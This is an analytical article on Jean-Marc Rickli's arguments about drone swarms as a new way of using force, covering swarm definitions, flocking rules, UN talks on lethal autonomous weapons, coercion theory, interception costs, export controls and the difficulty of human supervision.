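# Jean-Marc Rickli on drone swarms and the future of war

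## Rickli, and the idea of swarming before 2015

Jean-Marc Rickli is a Swiss scholar of international relations who studies how new technology affects war. He is Head of Global and Emerging Risks at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), a foundation for education and research that the Swiss government supports. He has argued that swarms of cheap, autonomous drones are a new way of using military force, and in 2018 he listed swarming fifth among such ways.

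Rickli took his doctorate at Oxford and taught at Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi. He then became an assistant professor in the Department of Defence Studies of King's College London, based at Qatar's staff college in Doha, according to the Gulf Research Meeting's *Dr. Jean-Marc Rickli*. He also takes part in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. GCSP's staff page, *Dr Jean-Marc Rickli*, calls him the centre's representative in the UN's expert group on the subject, while an earlier GCSP notice, *The Impact of Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability*, calls him an expert for the United Nations in that group. Under either description, he takes part as a specialist and does not speak for a state.

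### What counts as a swarm

A drone is an uncrewed vehicle, usually an aircraft, flown by a distant pilot or by its own software. In *The War in Ukraine*, Rickli and his GCSP colleague Federico Mantellassi (2024) define a swarm as a number of uncrewed vehicles or weapons that an operator sends out to achieve a common goal and that are "autonomously altering their behaviour based on communication with one another". Many drones in the same sky are therefore not necessarily a swarm. In an endnote, they credit the wording to Zachary Kallenborn and Philipp Bleek, two American specialists in weapons of mass destruction, who used it, also in quotation marks, in *Drones of Mass Destruction*, published by War on the Rocks in February 2019. That article condenses a longer study by Kallenborn and Bleek in the *Nonproliferation Review*, as Leong noted for Bleek's institute at Middlebury, so the definition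 probably goes back to that study.

The main difference between a swarm and massed drones is that the drones in a swarm communicate with one another. Suppose an attacker sends a hundred drones against one air-defence battery. If a pilot steers each drone by video link, the attacker needs a hundred pilots, and any coordination happens between the pilots. The attacker can do without pilots by loading a route into each drone before launch, but then the fortieth drone will fly into the same gun that destroyed the first, because the drones share no information. Massed drones of either kind may still get through, since a battery that can engage thirty targets at a time cannot engage a hundred. This effect, called saturation, requires only enough drones.

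In a swarm, by contrast, the drones would coordinate. Kallenborn and Bleek describe "sensor drones" that find a target or a defence and relay its position to the rest, which then steer around the danger, or an armed drone strikes it. The American analyst Paul Scharre had made the same distinction four years earlier, writing that "a deluge is not a swarm". In *Unleash the Swarm*, Scharre (2015) granted that large numbers bring major advantages and argued that coordination brings others.

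Communication is also a swarm's weakest point. An enemy can break up a swarm by jamming the signals between its drones, and War on the Rocks adds that an enemy could hijack it with false information. Massed drones are cruder but less vulnerable in this respect, because they don't rely on signals to each other. A hundred drones arriving together look much the same from the ground whether or not they are exchanging data, so film of a large attack cannot show whether a swarm carried it out.

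### Simple rules, group behaviour

It may seem that a hundred drones acting together must have a central computer telling each one where to go. They need not. In November 2018 armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement agency, held a workshop on swarming in the town of Thun, where Rickli was among the speakers. Another was Dario Floreano, a roboticist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. Sulmoni, in *Swarming and Machine Teaming*, a report of the day, recounts how Floreano went back to three rules that Craig Reynolds had devised in the 1980s for animating flocks in computer graphics. Applied to drones, they run as follows:

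- A drone that is too close to the others moves away.
- A drone that is flying in a different direction from the rest turns to align with them.
- A drone that is too far from the others moves back towards them.

Each rule needs only local information, namely the distance and heading of whichever drones are nearby. A programmer can write each one as a small correction to a drone's velocity and add the corrections together many times a second:

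new velocity = old velocity + *a* × (push away from close neighbours) + *b* × (turn towards their average heading) + *c* × (pull towards the middle of the group)

The weights *a*, *b* and *c* determine how the flock behaves. If *a* is too small the drones collide, and if *c* is too small they drift apart. If one drone at the edge swerves to avoid a mast and holds its new course, the alignment rule turns its neighbours slightly towards that course, and their own neighbours turn in response. The change of course can spread through the whole group even though most of the drones never detected the mast and no computer on the ground ordered the turn.

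Scharre gives an example from nature of a group making something like a choice. Ants returning from food leave a scent trail. Those on the shorter route get back sooner, so scent builds up faster there and draws more ants. The colony converges on the shorter route without any ant having compared the two.

Reynolds's rules produce only a flock, and a military swarm also needs a target and a task. The rules also expose a weakness in Kallenborn and Bleek's definition. A drone can follow all three by watching its neighbours through a camera, without sending or receiving a message, and it is unclear whether this counts as communication. It does if communication among robots can be "implicit", as Scharre allows. The distinction matters in war because an enemy can jam a radio link far more easily than a line of sight. Floreano's research, which armasuisse commissioned for rescue drones, found that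 drones can fly on their sensors without satellite navigation. Other problems were still open in 2018, including battery power and the difference in agility between quadcopters and fixed-wing aircraft. Titus Cieslewski of the University of Zurich was working on teams of drones that cannot see one another and must compare maps built from their camera images. He was trying to cut the data they exchange, because less traffic per drone would allow a larger team.

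### From melee to swarm

The military idea of swarming predates its application to robots. In *Swarming and the future of conflict*, which the American research institute RAND published in 2000 for the US Defense Department, Arquilla and Ronfeldt sorted the history of fighting into four forms: melee, mass, manoeuvre and swarm. They distinguished the forms by how much information fighters must have and share.

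In a melee everyone fights alone, and commanders can only shout and wave. Arquilla and Ronfeldt class ancient tribal battles as melees, along with the dogfights of the First World War, in which pilots could signal only by hand or by waggling their wings. Massed formations require written orders, signals, and the kind of drill that held a Greek phalanx sixteen ranks deep together. In manoeuvre, a commander divides the force into units under their own leaders, so that some can hold the enemy while others attack one small part of its line with superior strength. Writing made manoeuvre possible, and the telegraph and radio later extended it.

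The last is swarming, which Arquilla and Ronfeldt define as the "systematic pulsing of force and/or fire by dispersed, internetted units" that strike from all directions at once. The units come together to attack, separate, and come together again. Because they are small and scattered, they depend completely on fast and robust communications. Arquilla and Ronfeldt argue that this is why swarming appeared only occasionally before the information age, such as among the Parthians and the Mongols or in the air defence of Britain in 1940.

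Arquilla and Ronfeldt's own cases include failures. The Zulu army swarmed against the British in 1879 and lost after one early success. German submarines hunted in packs in the Atlantic and also lost. Arquilla and Ronfeldt concluded from these cases that information flows, and their disruption, are the key to swarming. They also warned that a swarm fighting at close range may slide into an uncontrolled melee, and that even a networked force would struggle against guerrillas hidden by the population. Later forms of warfare in their sequence do not make earlier ones useless. Armies that relied on mass overshadowed the great practitioners of manoeuvre for most of history, and over the past two centuries the two forms have traded places. Scharre, who misdates the study to 2005, oversimplifies it by summarising it as an evolution in which each form was superior to the one before.

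Arquilla and Ronfeldt saw the obstacle to swarming in how armies organise themselves, and did not expect a new machine to bring it about. They listed uncrewed aircraft among the tools that already existed. Their example was the *mitrailleuse*, an early machine gun that the French army had in 1870. It worked well, but because it was mounted on a gun carriage, the French kept it back with the artillery, where it did little good. Arquilla and Ronfeldt proposed a swarming force of people, organised into platoon-sized "pods" that joined in company-sized "clusters", and wanted to abolish many of the formations above company level.

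Scharre, a former US Army Ranger then at the Center for a New American Security in Washington, applied the idea to machines instead of soldiers. He began by noting that between 2001 and 2008 the base budgets of the US Navy and Air Force grew by 22 and 27 per cent after inflation, yet the number of ships fell by 10 per cent and the number of aircraft by 20 per cent, because each one cost so much more. Large numbers of cheap robots offered a way out. But an army that kept one remote pilot for every drone, as was the practice, would be short of pilots instead of aircraft, and its operations would be slower.

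Scharre's answer was to let the robots coordinate among themselves, and he thought swarming suited robots better than people. People fighting in a swarm struggle to share and process enough information, and their commanders must accept that an enemy may overwhelm a small, isolated unit. Robots can exchange data quickly, and an army can accept losing them. Scharre expected swarms to attack from several directions at once, repair gaps in a communications network, imitate a much larger force, and identify targets more reliably by a kind of vote.

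In 2015 these proposals had little practical experience behind them. The US Navy's research office had shown small boats escorting a ship in a mock exercise on the James River in 2014, and the Naval Postgraduate School was working towards an aerial contest between two teams of fifty drones. Scharre himself called concepts for military swarming "largely unexplored".

His argument is weaker on the question of control. Swarming also requires commanders to hand over control to whoever is closest to the fighting. In a robot force, software takes the place of the junior officer, who can refuse an order and stand trial. Scharre's formula was "human command at the mission level," meaning that a person sets the task and the machines divide up the work. He did not settle whether that person must approve each target.

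Rickli's picture of a working swarm is roughly Arquilla and Ronfeldt's tactic carried out by Scharre's machines. At Thun, Sulmoni reports, he described a large number of small, manoeuvrable units with sensors, which can act together to concentrate firepower and speed in a way not seen before. In the list where he ranked swarming fifth, however, Rickli was sorting strategies for using force, not ways of arranging fighters on a battlefield.

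### Autonomous weapons and the UN talks

An autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without further human action. UN documents call these "lethal autonomous weapon systems", or LAWS. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS, provisionally covers a combination of weapons and other components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The experts spent two years debating whether to include the word "identify". Selection is the central element, according to *Target Selection by Machines*, a 2026 analysis from the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy at West Point. Software that recommends targets to an officer falls outside the definition, and so does a missile that flies to a target someone has already chosen.

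Swarms and autonomous weapons therefore overlap but are not the same. A swarm that only takes photographs is not an autonomous weapon, though a single drone that picks its own target is. A swarm becomes an autonomous weapon when its drones choose among themselves what to strike. The draft refers to "one or more weapons", so it seems to treat such a swarm as one system, even if one drone found the target and another hit it.

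Many participants in the talks want to apply the standard of meaningful human control, which requires people to understand and influence each use of force enough to be responsible for it. George Woodhams of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research told the Thun workshop that the standard's ethical grounds were human agency in decisions to kill, human dignity and accountability. People still dispute how much control is enough, and swarms later became a hard case. They also disagree about the term itself. The draft in Geneva uses "context appropriate human judgment and control", while the International Committee of the Red Cross kept the older term in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), an appeal to governments that November.

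The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons on humanitarian grounds. Its members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014, at first informally and later through the expert group. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) points out. The experts adopted a report on their last three years of work in September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). In November about 100 countries pressed for binding rules, which the United States, Russia and Israel opposed. Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, reports that the members settled for two more years of talks and left open whether any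 future rules would bind them.

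## 2015 to 2018: swarming as a fifth way of using force

### Geneva, April 2015

Rickli spoke about swarming in April 2015 at the UN's second informal CCW meeting on autonomous weapons, which lasted five days and drew 90 countries. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' page for the meeting, *Réunion d'experts de 2015 sur les systèmes d'armes létales autonomes*, lists him as a speaker on the afternoon of 16 April, alongside Monika Chansoria and Michael Horowitz. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts* lists him under King's College London. His paper was titled "Some Considerations of the Impact of LAWS on International Security", and its subtitle added strategic stability, non-state actors and future prospects. Rickli uses "strategic stability" to mean that no state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up its nuclear forces.

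According to *Perils of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Proliferation* (Chertoff, 2018), Rickli warned that autonomous weapons would be valuable to non-state actors, which might acquire them and use them for indiscriminate violence and terrorism. Philip Chertoff, then a Harvard law student who had spent that spring at GCSP, thanks Rickli for comments on his draft. The summary is therefore probably accurate, but the paper is not an independent check on Rickli's argument.

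The delegates' questions suggest what else Rickli raised. Mary Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban, and recorded the exchange in *Report on Activities* (2015). According to her record, China asked Rickli to say more about swarming, which its delegate took to mean "massive use of such weapons system like insects in a swarm" against a country or a city. That describes massed drones, since it leaves out the coordination. Greece asked whether anyone could trace an attack by autonomous weapons back to the people behind it, and Austria asked how such weapons would serve attack and defence.

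Iraq's delegate raised a more immediate worry. The delegate said Islamic State forces had already bought armed drones on the black market, and asked how governments could keep terrorists from getting these or autonomous weapons. Jordan supported Iraq, and Sierra Leone shared the concern. Russia then observed that the members had agreed the year before not to discuss drones in this forum. Russia's objection was procedural, but it had some substance. The drones that worried Iraq had human pilots, while the meeting was about weapons that choose their own targets, so evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other.

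Guglielmo Tamburrini also raised swarms on the same day as Rickli, speaking for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics that favours a ban. In *ICRAC statement on Overarching issues, 2015 CCW Expert Meeting*, Tamburrini (2015) singled out swarms that could attack a great many military targets at once, and feared an arms race that might unsettle even the nuclear balance. He added that this danger would remain even if the weapons could obey the laws of war perfectly. UNODA files his statement under the morning session, so he was probably not reacting to Rickli. Two weeks earlier, CNAS's *Counter-Swarm* (2015), a commentary from the Washington institute where Scharre worked, had warned that swarm technology came largely from commercial firms and would therefore be widely available, and that some states and armed groups might adopt it more eagerly than the United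 States.

According to Sulmoni, the UN researcher George Woodhams told the 2018 Thun workshop that nobody had specifically mentioned swarming in four years of UN talks. Wareham's record and Tamburrini's statement both show that someone had. Woodhams seems to have overlooked this, although he may have meant only the later, formal expert group.

### Chertoff's case for export controls

Chertoff wanted governments to act on the warning. He complained that at the expert group's session in April 2018 they discussed how states should develop and control autonomous weapons but hardly touched on who else might get them. He considered armed groups the greater danger because they could field such weapons sooner. A professional army waits until it can predict what a weapon will do, but a group that wants to terrify civilians does not need to, because killing the wrong people still serves that aim.

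As a remedy, Chertoff proposed adding military autonomous weapons and their critical components to the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement. About forty states agree on this list, which covers arms and goods with both civilian and military uses. Each member writes the list into its own export rules, so a company needs a licence to sell a listed item abroad. The members also share information about sales they have allowed or refused.

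Chertoff admitted that the Arrangement had gone wrong before. In 2013 its members tried to restrict trade in surveillance software, but their wording was so broad that it also covered tools security researchers need to find and repair flaws. They did not agree on a correction until December 2017, and it addressed only some of the complaints. He concluded that the wording needs care. He thought autonomous weapons were an easier case because few countries outside the Arrangement or its standards were developing them. China weakens this argument, since it is not a member and Chertoff himself names it among the countries that have used Harpy or Harop, Israeli munitions that circle over an area, search for targets and attack what they find.

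A more basic objection is that an armed group can buy a drone in a shop and modify it. Chertoff replied that a group can download explicit knowledge, such as a blueprint, but has to build up tacit knowledge, the intuition that comes from working with a technology. He thought this explained why home-made armed drones had stayed so crude. One Mexican cartel's drone, for example, carried its bomb on a string. The Islamic State fired chemical weapons only after Iraqi Sunni militants had worked on them for nearly two decades. Its hackers bought their tools on the dark web because they were bad at making their own.

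This is a good reason not to expect home-made swarms soon, since a group would have to write the coordinating software, fit it to its aircraft and test it. It is a less convincing defence of export controls, because if terrorists can put up with an unreliable weapon, as Chertoff says, a crude one from a shop may be all they need. He conceded that controls can only make weapons harder to acquire, and compared them to a series of overlapping sieves. His paper covers autonomous weapons in general and does not treat swarms separately, so it is relevant to who might acquire such weapons but hardly to whether swarming is a new way of using force.

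### Denial, punishment, risk, decapitation

Rickli published on neighbouring subjects in 2018. The July/August issue of *UN Special*, a magazine for UN staff in Geneva, carried an article of his on autonomy, artificial intelligence and strategic stability, which GCSP describes as a discussion of artificial intelligence, human activities and future autonomous weapons. In November he published a paper on artificial intelligence and the Arab Gulf states. That month he also gave the talk in Thun in which he ranked swarming fifth. The only known account of it is Sulmoni's, and the wording is hers. In her report the ways of using force are these (the examples for denial and decapitation are added here):

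- Denial is aimed mainly at the enemy's military. An air force practises it when it bombs the tanks and supply columns that an invader needs to hold ground.
- Punishment hits civilians and infrastructure, so that pressure reaches the government indirectly. Rickli counted terrorism as punishment.
- Risk consists in threatening to escalate, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Cold War.
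- Decapitation eliminates the enemy's leaders with the help of technology such as drones. American drone strikes on al-Qaeda commanders are an example.
- Swarming, the fifth, is attack by many small, coordinated units.

The first four have the same names as the types of coercion that the American political scientist Robert Pape set out in *Bombing to Win* (1996), his study of air campaigns. Sulmoni does not mention Pape, but Rickli probably took the list from him.

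Pape asked how bombing can make a government give in before it has lost the war outright. He expressed the government's reasoning as a sum:

*R* = *B* × *p(B)* − *C* × *p(C)*

Here *R* is the value of continuing to resist, *B* is what the government hopes to gain by holding out, *C* is the harm it may suffer by doing so, and *p(B)* and *p(C)* are the chances of each. Once *R* falls below zero, the government should concede. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *B* is 100, *C* is 60 and both chances are one half. Then *R* is 50 − 30 = 20, and the government fights on.

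Each type of coercion changes a different part of the sum. Denial lowers *p(B)*. If the attacker destroys enough of the army to cut the chance of success to 0.2, *R* becomes 20 − 30 = −10. Punishment raises *C*, and if *C* reaches 110, *R* falls to −5. Risk raises *p(C)*, typically through attacks that start small and threaten to get worse. Decapitation is harder to match to one part of the sum. An attacker may hope that new leaders will value the war differently, or that an army without orders will fight badly, which would be close to denial. Pape concluded that denial was the type most likely to work in conventional war and that punishment rarely worked.

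No term in this sum is specific to swarming. A swarm that destroys air-defence radars lowers *p(B)*, and the same swarm attacking power stations raises *C*. A commander could also use it to hit one substation a week and threaten the rest, or to attack a general's convoy. The four types differ in what the attacker strikes or threatens and in why that should make the enemy yield, whereas swarming is a way of carrying out the strike. It therefore looks like a tactic that could serve any of the four, which is also how Arquilla and Ronfeldt treat it in their definition.

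Rickli could reply that he was listing ways of using force in general, and that force can also conquer without persuading anyone. But manoeuvre and siege can conquer too, and he did not list them. He could also reply that decapitation, at least as Sulmoni reports it, already depends partly on a technology. If precise weapons justified including decapitation, cheap coordinated ones might justify including swarming. Unlike swarming, however, decapitation still specifies a target, the leadership.

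Sulmoni also calls swarming the fifth "evolution" of military strategy, which could be read as the more defensible claim that swarms might change how well the other four ways of using force work, for instance by making denial affordable for a weak state, without being a fifth way themselves. A tactic can have strategic effects. Johnson (2020), in *AI, Drone Swarming, and Escalation Risks in Future Warfare*, for example, refers to swarming "tactics" but still expects them to affect deterrence between nuclear powers, because a state that fears losing its weapons to a sudden attack may feel pressed to use them first. Sulmoni describes swarming as mainly a battlefield tactic and reports that Rickli presented it as a means for the weaker side in an unequal war.

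In support, Rickli said that swarming had already appeared in cyber attacks and that 3D printing of drones and gun components would have important implications. He concluded that if swarming became a mainstream strategy, the world should expect more conflict. Sulmoni does not record his reasoning, but one plausible argument is that more actors can afford to attack if attacking becomes cheap while defending stays expensive.

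### What a cheap attack costs the defender

armasuisse held the workshop partly because no efficient defence against a swarm existed. Georg Dietz, of the German company IABG, also put a figure on the rising prices that had troubled Scharre: each new fighter aircraft, he told the workshop, costs at least twice as much as its predecessor.

A hypothetical attack shows how large numbers of cheap drones strain a defence. The attacker sends fifty drones at $20,000 each, for a total of $1 million. The defender fires each interceptor at a different drone, so the number shot down is the number of interceptors multiplied by their success rate.

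| Interceptors | Price of each | Success rate | Defender spends | Drones shot down | Drones that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $1 million | 90% | $20 million | 18 | 32 |
| 50 | $1 million | 90% | $50 million | 45 | 5 |
| 50 | $5,000 | 80% | $250,000 | 40 | 10 |
| 50 | $5,000 | 50% | $250,000 | 25 | 25 |

A defender with 20 expensive missiles spends 20 times as much as the attacker, and 32 drones still get through. The missiles work well, but there are too few of them. Fifty would stop nearly everything, but few armies could afford that night after night.

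Fifty cheap interceptors reverse the advantage. The cost of destroying one drone is the price of an interceptor divided by its success rate. That is about $1.1 million for the expensive missile and $6,250 for the cheap interceptor, less than a third of the drone's price. The attacker now runs out of money first. The advantage of cheap drones therefore depends on the defender's costs and stocks. The value of the target matters too. A $1 million missile is worth firing to save a $100 million radar, provided that another missile is ready for the next wave.

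The first three rows apply to both massed drones and swarms. If coordination cuts the success rate of the cheap interceptors from 80 to 50 per cent, as in the last row, fifteen more drones get through for the same money. That difference is what swarming would add to saturation, and in 2018 nobody could say from experience how large it was.

### Mosul

In Thun, Rickli cited the battle for the Iraqi city of Mosul as his evidence from an actual war. Sulmoni reports that drones operated by the Islamic State killed several Iraqi soldiers there in 2017. A higher figure, of up to 30 killed in a single week, is best treated as unconfirmed. Rickli considered the attacks the first case in which the West had lost tactical supremacy in the air.

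That is true only in a narrow sense. The dead soldiers were Iraqi, and the American-led coalition's aircraft still controlled the sky over the city. But they could not control the air just above the streets, where a small drone could hover over a group of soldiers and drop a bomb. Losing control there mattered because troops who had not had to fear attack from above now did.

The drones in Mosul were not a swarm, however. Chertoff describes the Islamic State's aircraft as modified commercial models under remote control, which dropped bombs or crashed into their targets, and he found little sophistication in how they delivered munitions. Mosul is good evidence that a weak force can hurt a stronger one with cheap aircraft, but it doesn't show what coordination among drones would add.

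A better candidate came in January 2018, when several drones attacked a Russian base in Syria in what some observers called the first swarm attack. Markus Hoepflinger, of the Swiss Drones and Robotics Centre, told the workshop that swarming could come to dominate war, and pointed to experiments in Russia, China, the United States and Israel. But he did not think this had happened yet, and Sulmoni's account of his talk calls that description of the Syrian attack questionable.

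### The doubters at Thun

Martin Hagström, of the Swedish Defence Research Agency, said the aim was to have cheap, efficient machines that needed few operators on the ground. He did not see large numbers as the difficulty, but he doubted whether the machines could stay cheap against a capable enemy. Swarms relied on satellite navigation, and an enemy with good electronic equipment could disrupt their communications. Drones robust enough to withstand this were expensive, so he expected armed forces to wait some time before adopting swarms.

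His objection concerns the central claim of the cost argument. If protection against jamming raised the price of each drone in the invented example from $20,000 to $100,000, the attacker's $1 million would buy ten drones instead of fifty. The defender with twenty expensive missiles could then fire two at each drone and would probably stop them all. Floreano's sensor-guided drones partly address the objection, but they are designed for rescue work, where nobody tries to bring them down.

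Hagström's other worry was testing. A military system must be stable and predictable, and the designers of an autonomous one need to foresee the very wide range of events it has to cope with. Simulation can cover many of these events, but open-air trials are much harder, partly because flight-safety rules limit where drones may fly.

Vincent Boulanin, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, considered targeting the most critical problem. Machines could process images but could not generalise from earlier situations, apply common sense or tell a civilian from a military target. A swarm might therefore be able to fly together, share information and watch an area long before it could properly choose whom to attack. Swarms could still scout, or strike targets that a person has picked. But the targeting problem is a serious obstacle to autonomous swarms, at least for an army that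 means to obey the law. The objection applies less to Rickli's 2015 warning, because that concerned groups that might attack indiscriminately on purpose.

Both men were specialists on the subject. *Swarm Robotics* (2020), a study by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), thanks Boulanin for a background paper on swarming and Hagström for reviewing the text.

Marco Detratti of the European Defence Agency, an EU body, was the most hopeful of the three. His agency had been looking for uses for swarms since 2010, and he expected them to save money and manpower and to keep soldiers out of danger on land, at sea and in the air. But the machines still used too much power and were not intelligent enough, and engineers had yet to find out what a swarm would do if it lost communication or if someone fed it false information. Armed forces would also have to change their doctrine, training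 and culture.

Detratti added that no real autonomous systems were in operation. A month earlier, Chertoff had listed several weapons with some autonomy that were already in use, including Harpy and a South Korean sentry gun that finds its own targets, but none of them were swarms. The statements are compatible because Chertoff called these weapons semi-autonomous and saw autonomy as growing with each new model.

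## 2019 to 2023: cheap copies, arms control and human control

### Cheap copies

In May 2019, six months after the Thun workshop, Rickli published an essay on how artificial intelligence might affect nuclear deterrence. It is a chapter of *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, which Vincent Boulanin, one of the doubters at Thun, edited for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Rickli wrote about AI and autonomy in general and did not discuss swarms, but he used drones to illustrate how a technology spreads.

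Rickli argues that a new technology is expensive to develop but becomes much cheaper once companies sell it. Armed drones first appeared during the Vietnam War, but armed groups could not get them until the end of the 2000s. He expected software to spread faster, because much of it is open source, so anyone may download and change the code, and because copying a finished algorithm costs almost nothing. Attacks would then take less money and fewer people, and attackers would feel more distant from their victims, so more people would attack, and more often. For this last claim he cites a 2018 report by Miles Brundage and colleagues on malicious uses of AI.

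Rickli concluded that arms control needs new mechanisms. They should cover both conventional and nuclear weapons, and they should deal with "horizontal" spread to lesser powers as well as "vertical" spread to non-state groups. (Nuclear specialists normally use "vertical" for the growth of an existing arsenal.)

He made the point about copying more strongly in *Surrogate warfare and the transformation of war in the 2020s* (2021), an article on GCSP's website. Once someone releases code, he wrote, "there is no way you can stop it from proliferating". His new example was the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh. By his figures, Armenia lost 47 per cent of its combat vehicles and 93 per cent of its artillery in six weeks against Azerbaijan, a small state with armed drones. The example supports his claim about prices better than his claim about code, because Azerbaijan bought its main attack drones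 as finished aircraft from Turkey and Israel, and both governments could have blocked the exports.

For swarms, much depends on what a copier still has to pay for. Let *D* be the cost of developing the coordinating software, *A* the cost of adapting a copy to other aircraft and testing it, *n* the number of drones and *c* the price of each:

developer's cost = *D* + *n* × *c*

copier's cost = *A* + *n* × *c*

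Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software costs $50 million to develop and the attacker wants 100 drones at $2,000 each. The developer pays $50.2 million. If adapting the copied software costs $100,000, the copier pays $300,000, which many armed groups could afford. If adapting it costs $5 million, the copier pays $5.2 million, which few groups could afford even though it is about a tenth of what the developer pays. Rickli gives good reasons to think that the copier avoids the development cost, *D*, but he does not show that the adaptation cost, *A*, is small. Chertoff's point about tacit knowledge was that adaptation is often expensive.

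### What an inspector could count

Arms control has usually limited physical objects. In the 1987 INF Treaty, for instance, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors could check this because such missiles are large, have no civilian use and are hard to replace.

None of this holds for a swarm made from commercial parts. A state might own five hundred quadcopters for surveying farmland. One evening its army could fit each with a small explosive and load software that lets them divide up targets. An inspector who visited that morning would have found no weapons. Banning that model of quadcopter would hurt farmers, and the army would move its software to another model after some retuning. Inspecting the software would be no easier, because the army could replace it an hour after the inspector left.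 The army would also be unlikely to show anyone the real version, since an enemy who knows the code can look for ways to mislead the swarm.

A state deters a nuclear attack by keeping some nuclear weapons that would survive it, usually on submarines or mobile trucks. Rickli also feared that AI-assisted tracking could expose these weapons, and that even a rival's belief in such tracking would be destabilising. Another contributor to Boulanin's volume suggested that swarms might one day help to find dispersed mobile launchers, and gave the example of Perdix, a swarm of small drones that the US Air Force was testing.

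Some invented figures show how this might work. A launcher that left its base an hour ago at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in a circle of about 5,000 square kilometres. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour and sees a strip half a kilometre wide searches 50 square kilometres in an hour, so a hundred drones could search the whole circle in that time if they coordinated to avoid covering the same ground twice. But by the end of that hour the launcher could be 80 kilometres from its base, and the circle would be four times as large. The same contributor therefore did not expect Perdix or its successors to upset the nuclear order on their own.

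A treaty that counts nuclear weapons would not count these drones, and they can threaten nuclear forces without forming a swarm. *Du drone à l'essaim* (Cuer, 2026), an article in the French journal Le Rubicon, reconstructs a Ukrainian attack of June 2025 in which some twenty drones rose from a container beside a Russian air base and hit about ten aircraft from Russia's strategic bomber fleet. Cheap conventional drones damaged part of a nuclear force, as Rickli's argument would suggest, although human operators coordinated the attack from a bunker 1,900 kilometres away.

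Rules can still apply to what people do with drones. Nuclear powers could promise not to attack one another's launchers or early-warning systems with drones of any kind. Nobody could verify the promise in advance, but a breach would be obvious afterwards. Rickli asked nuclear powers to communicate clearly and accurately about their AI capabilities, which would address false beliefs more directly. States could also forbid autonomous attacks on people, train their soldiers to follow the ban and punish those who break it. Neither rule would restrain a group that already means to murder civilians. Governments can use export controls of the kind Chertoff proposed against such groups, and these would work best on things with little civilian use, such as warheads, fuses and complete munitions. A single mechanism therefore seems unlikely to do everything Rickli wanted.

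### Distance and control

Also in 2019, Rickli and Andreas Krieg of King's College London published *Surrogate Warfare*, a book about handing over the fighting itself. They use "surrogate" for whoever or whatever takes on some of the burden of a war for a "patron", usually a state. Surrogates can be militias, mercenaries, other governments or machines. In his 2021 article, Rickli named the inclusion of machines as the difference between surrogate warfare and the older idea of proxy warfare.

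The patron gains distance from the war, because its own soldiers do not die, the war is less of a burden at home, and the patron can deny responsibility. A review from NDU Press (2020) highlighted the book's image of the state as "a remote manager of violence". In exchange, the patron loses some control. John Williams (2020), in a review also titled *Surrogate Warfare*, explains that states must let surrogates pursue some aims of their own, and that in the extreme case a state merely benefits from what its surrogate would have done anyway.

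This account fits a militia better than a swarm. A militia has its own aims and may disobey, so a patron can bribe it, threaten it or cut off its weapons, but a drone has no aims to bargain over. The patron loses control of a machine when it follows instructions in a way nobody foresaw, which calls for testing and better instructions. But Williams reports a separate argument by Krieg and Rickli that technological surrogates may come to act so autonomously and quickly that meaningful human control becomes increasingly redundant. Much of the innovation also happens in private companies, where arms-control conventions and government research budgets have less influence.

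Williams was impressed by the book but thought its chapter on ethics was probably the weakest. He also found that it neglected some remedies, such as making software engineers answerable under the law of armed conflict and drawing on the culture of technology companies. Krieg and Rickli themselves mention that Google left Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, largely because its staff objected.

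Rickli's writing on human control mostly concerns autonomous technology in general. *Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*, a later chapter he wrote with Mantellassi, likewise introduces autonomous weapons as part of a debate over whether AI will bring the next military revolution. Rickli and Mantellassi's most direct statement on swarms is the definition they adopted in 2024, in which a person is in charge of the launch and the goal. The claim that a swarm escapes human control after that is an inference from Rickli's general argument. Whether the inference is sound depends on which difficulty of control one means.

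### Why a swarm is hard to supervise

The simplest difficulty is the number of people needed to check targets. If each of *N* drones proposes a target every *T* seconds and a person needs *t* seconds to check a proposal, the swarm needs *N* × *t* / *T* people. If a hundred drones each propose a target every five minutes and each check takes ten seconds, the swarm needs 100 × 10 / 300, or between three and four people. An army could assign four, but that would use some of the manpower that swarms were supposed to save.

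More staff do not help when there is too little time for the check. A drone that spots a vehicle 300 metres ahead and flies at 50 metres a second arrives in six seconds, but the check takes ten. The drone could circle while it waits, but the vehicle may escape or shoot it down, and an enemy whose drones do not wait will strike first. Because of this pressure, the SIPRI contributor who wrote about Perdix concluded that "autonomy begets autonomy".

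Rickli illustrates machines acting unsupervised with a 2016 hacking contest for autonomous programs, run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. One program stopped halfway through. Another repaired some damage but in doing so crippled the machine it was meant to protect.

Unexpected group behaviour would remain even if people had plenty of time. Suppose each drone joins an attack whenever it detects two neighbours attacking. Two drones mistake a bus for a troop carrier, their neighbours join in, then their neighbours' neighbours, and forty drones hit the bus. A programmer reading the code would find a sensible rule for concentrating fire, but the outcome depended on how closely the drones were flying and on two of them making the same mistake. UNIDIR found no general method for explaining how the rules for individual robots produce the behaviour of the group.

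This is different from the "black box" in Rickli's SIPRI essay, an algorithm whose reasoning nobody can retrace, which leaves an operator to trust its output or ignore it. A single drone can run such an algorithm. Reynolds's flocking rules are short enough for anyone to read, but a flock that follows them can still surprise its programmer. A swarm that recognises targets with a learned algorithm would have both problems.

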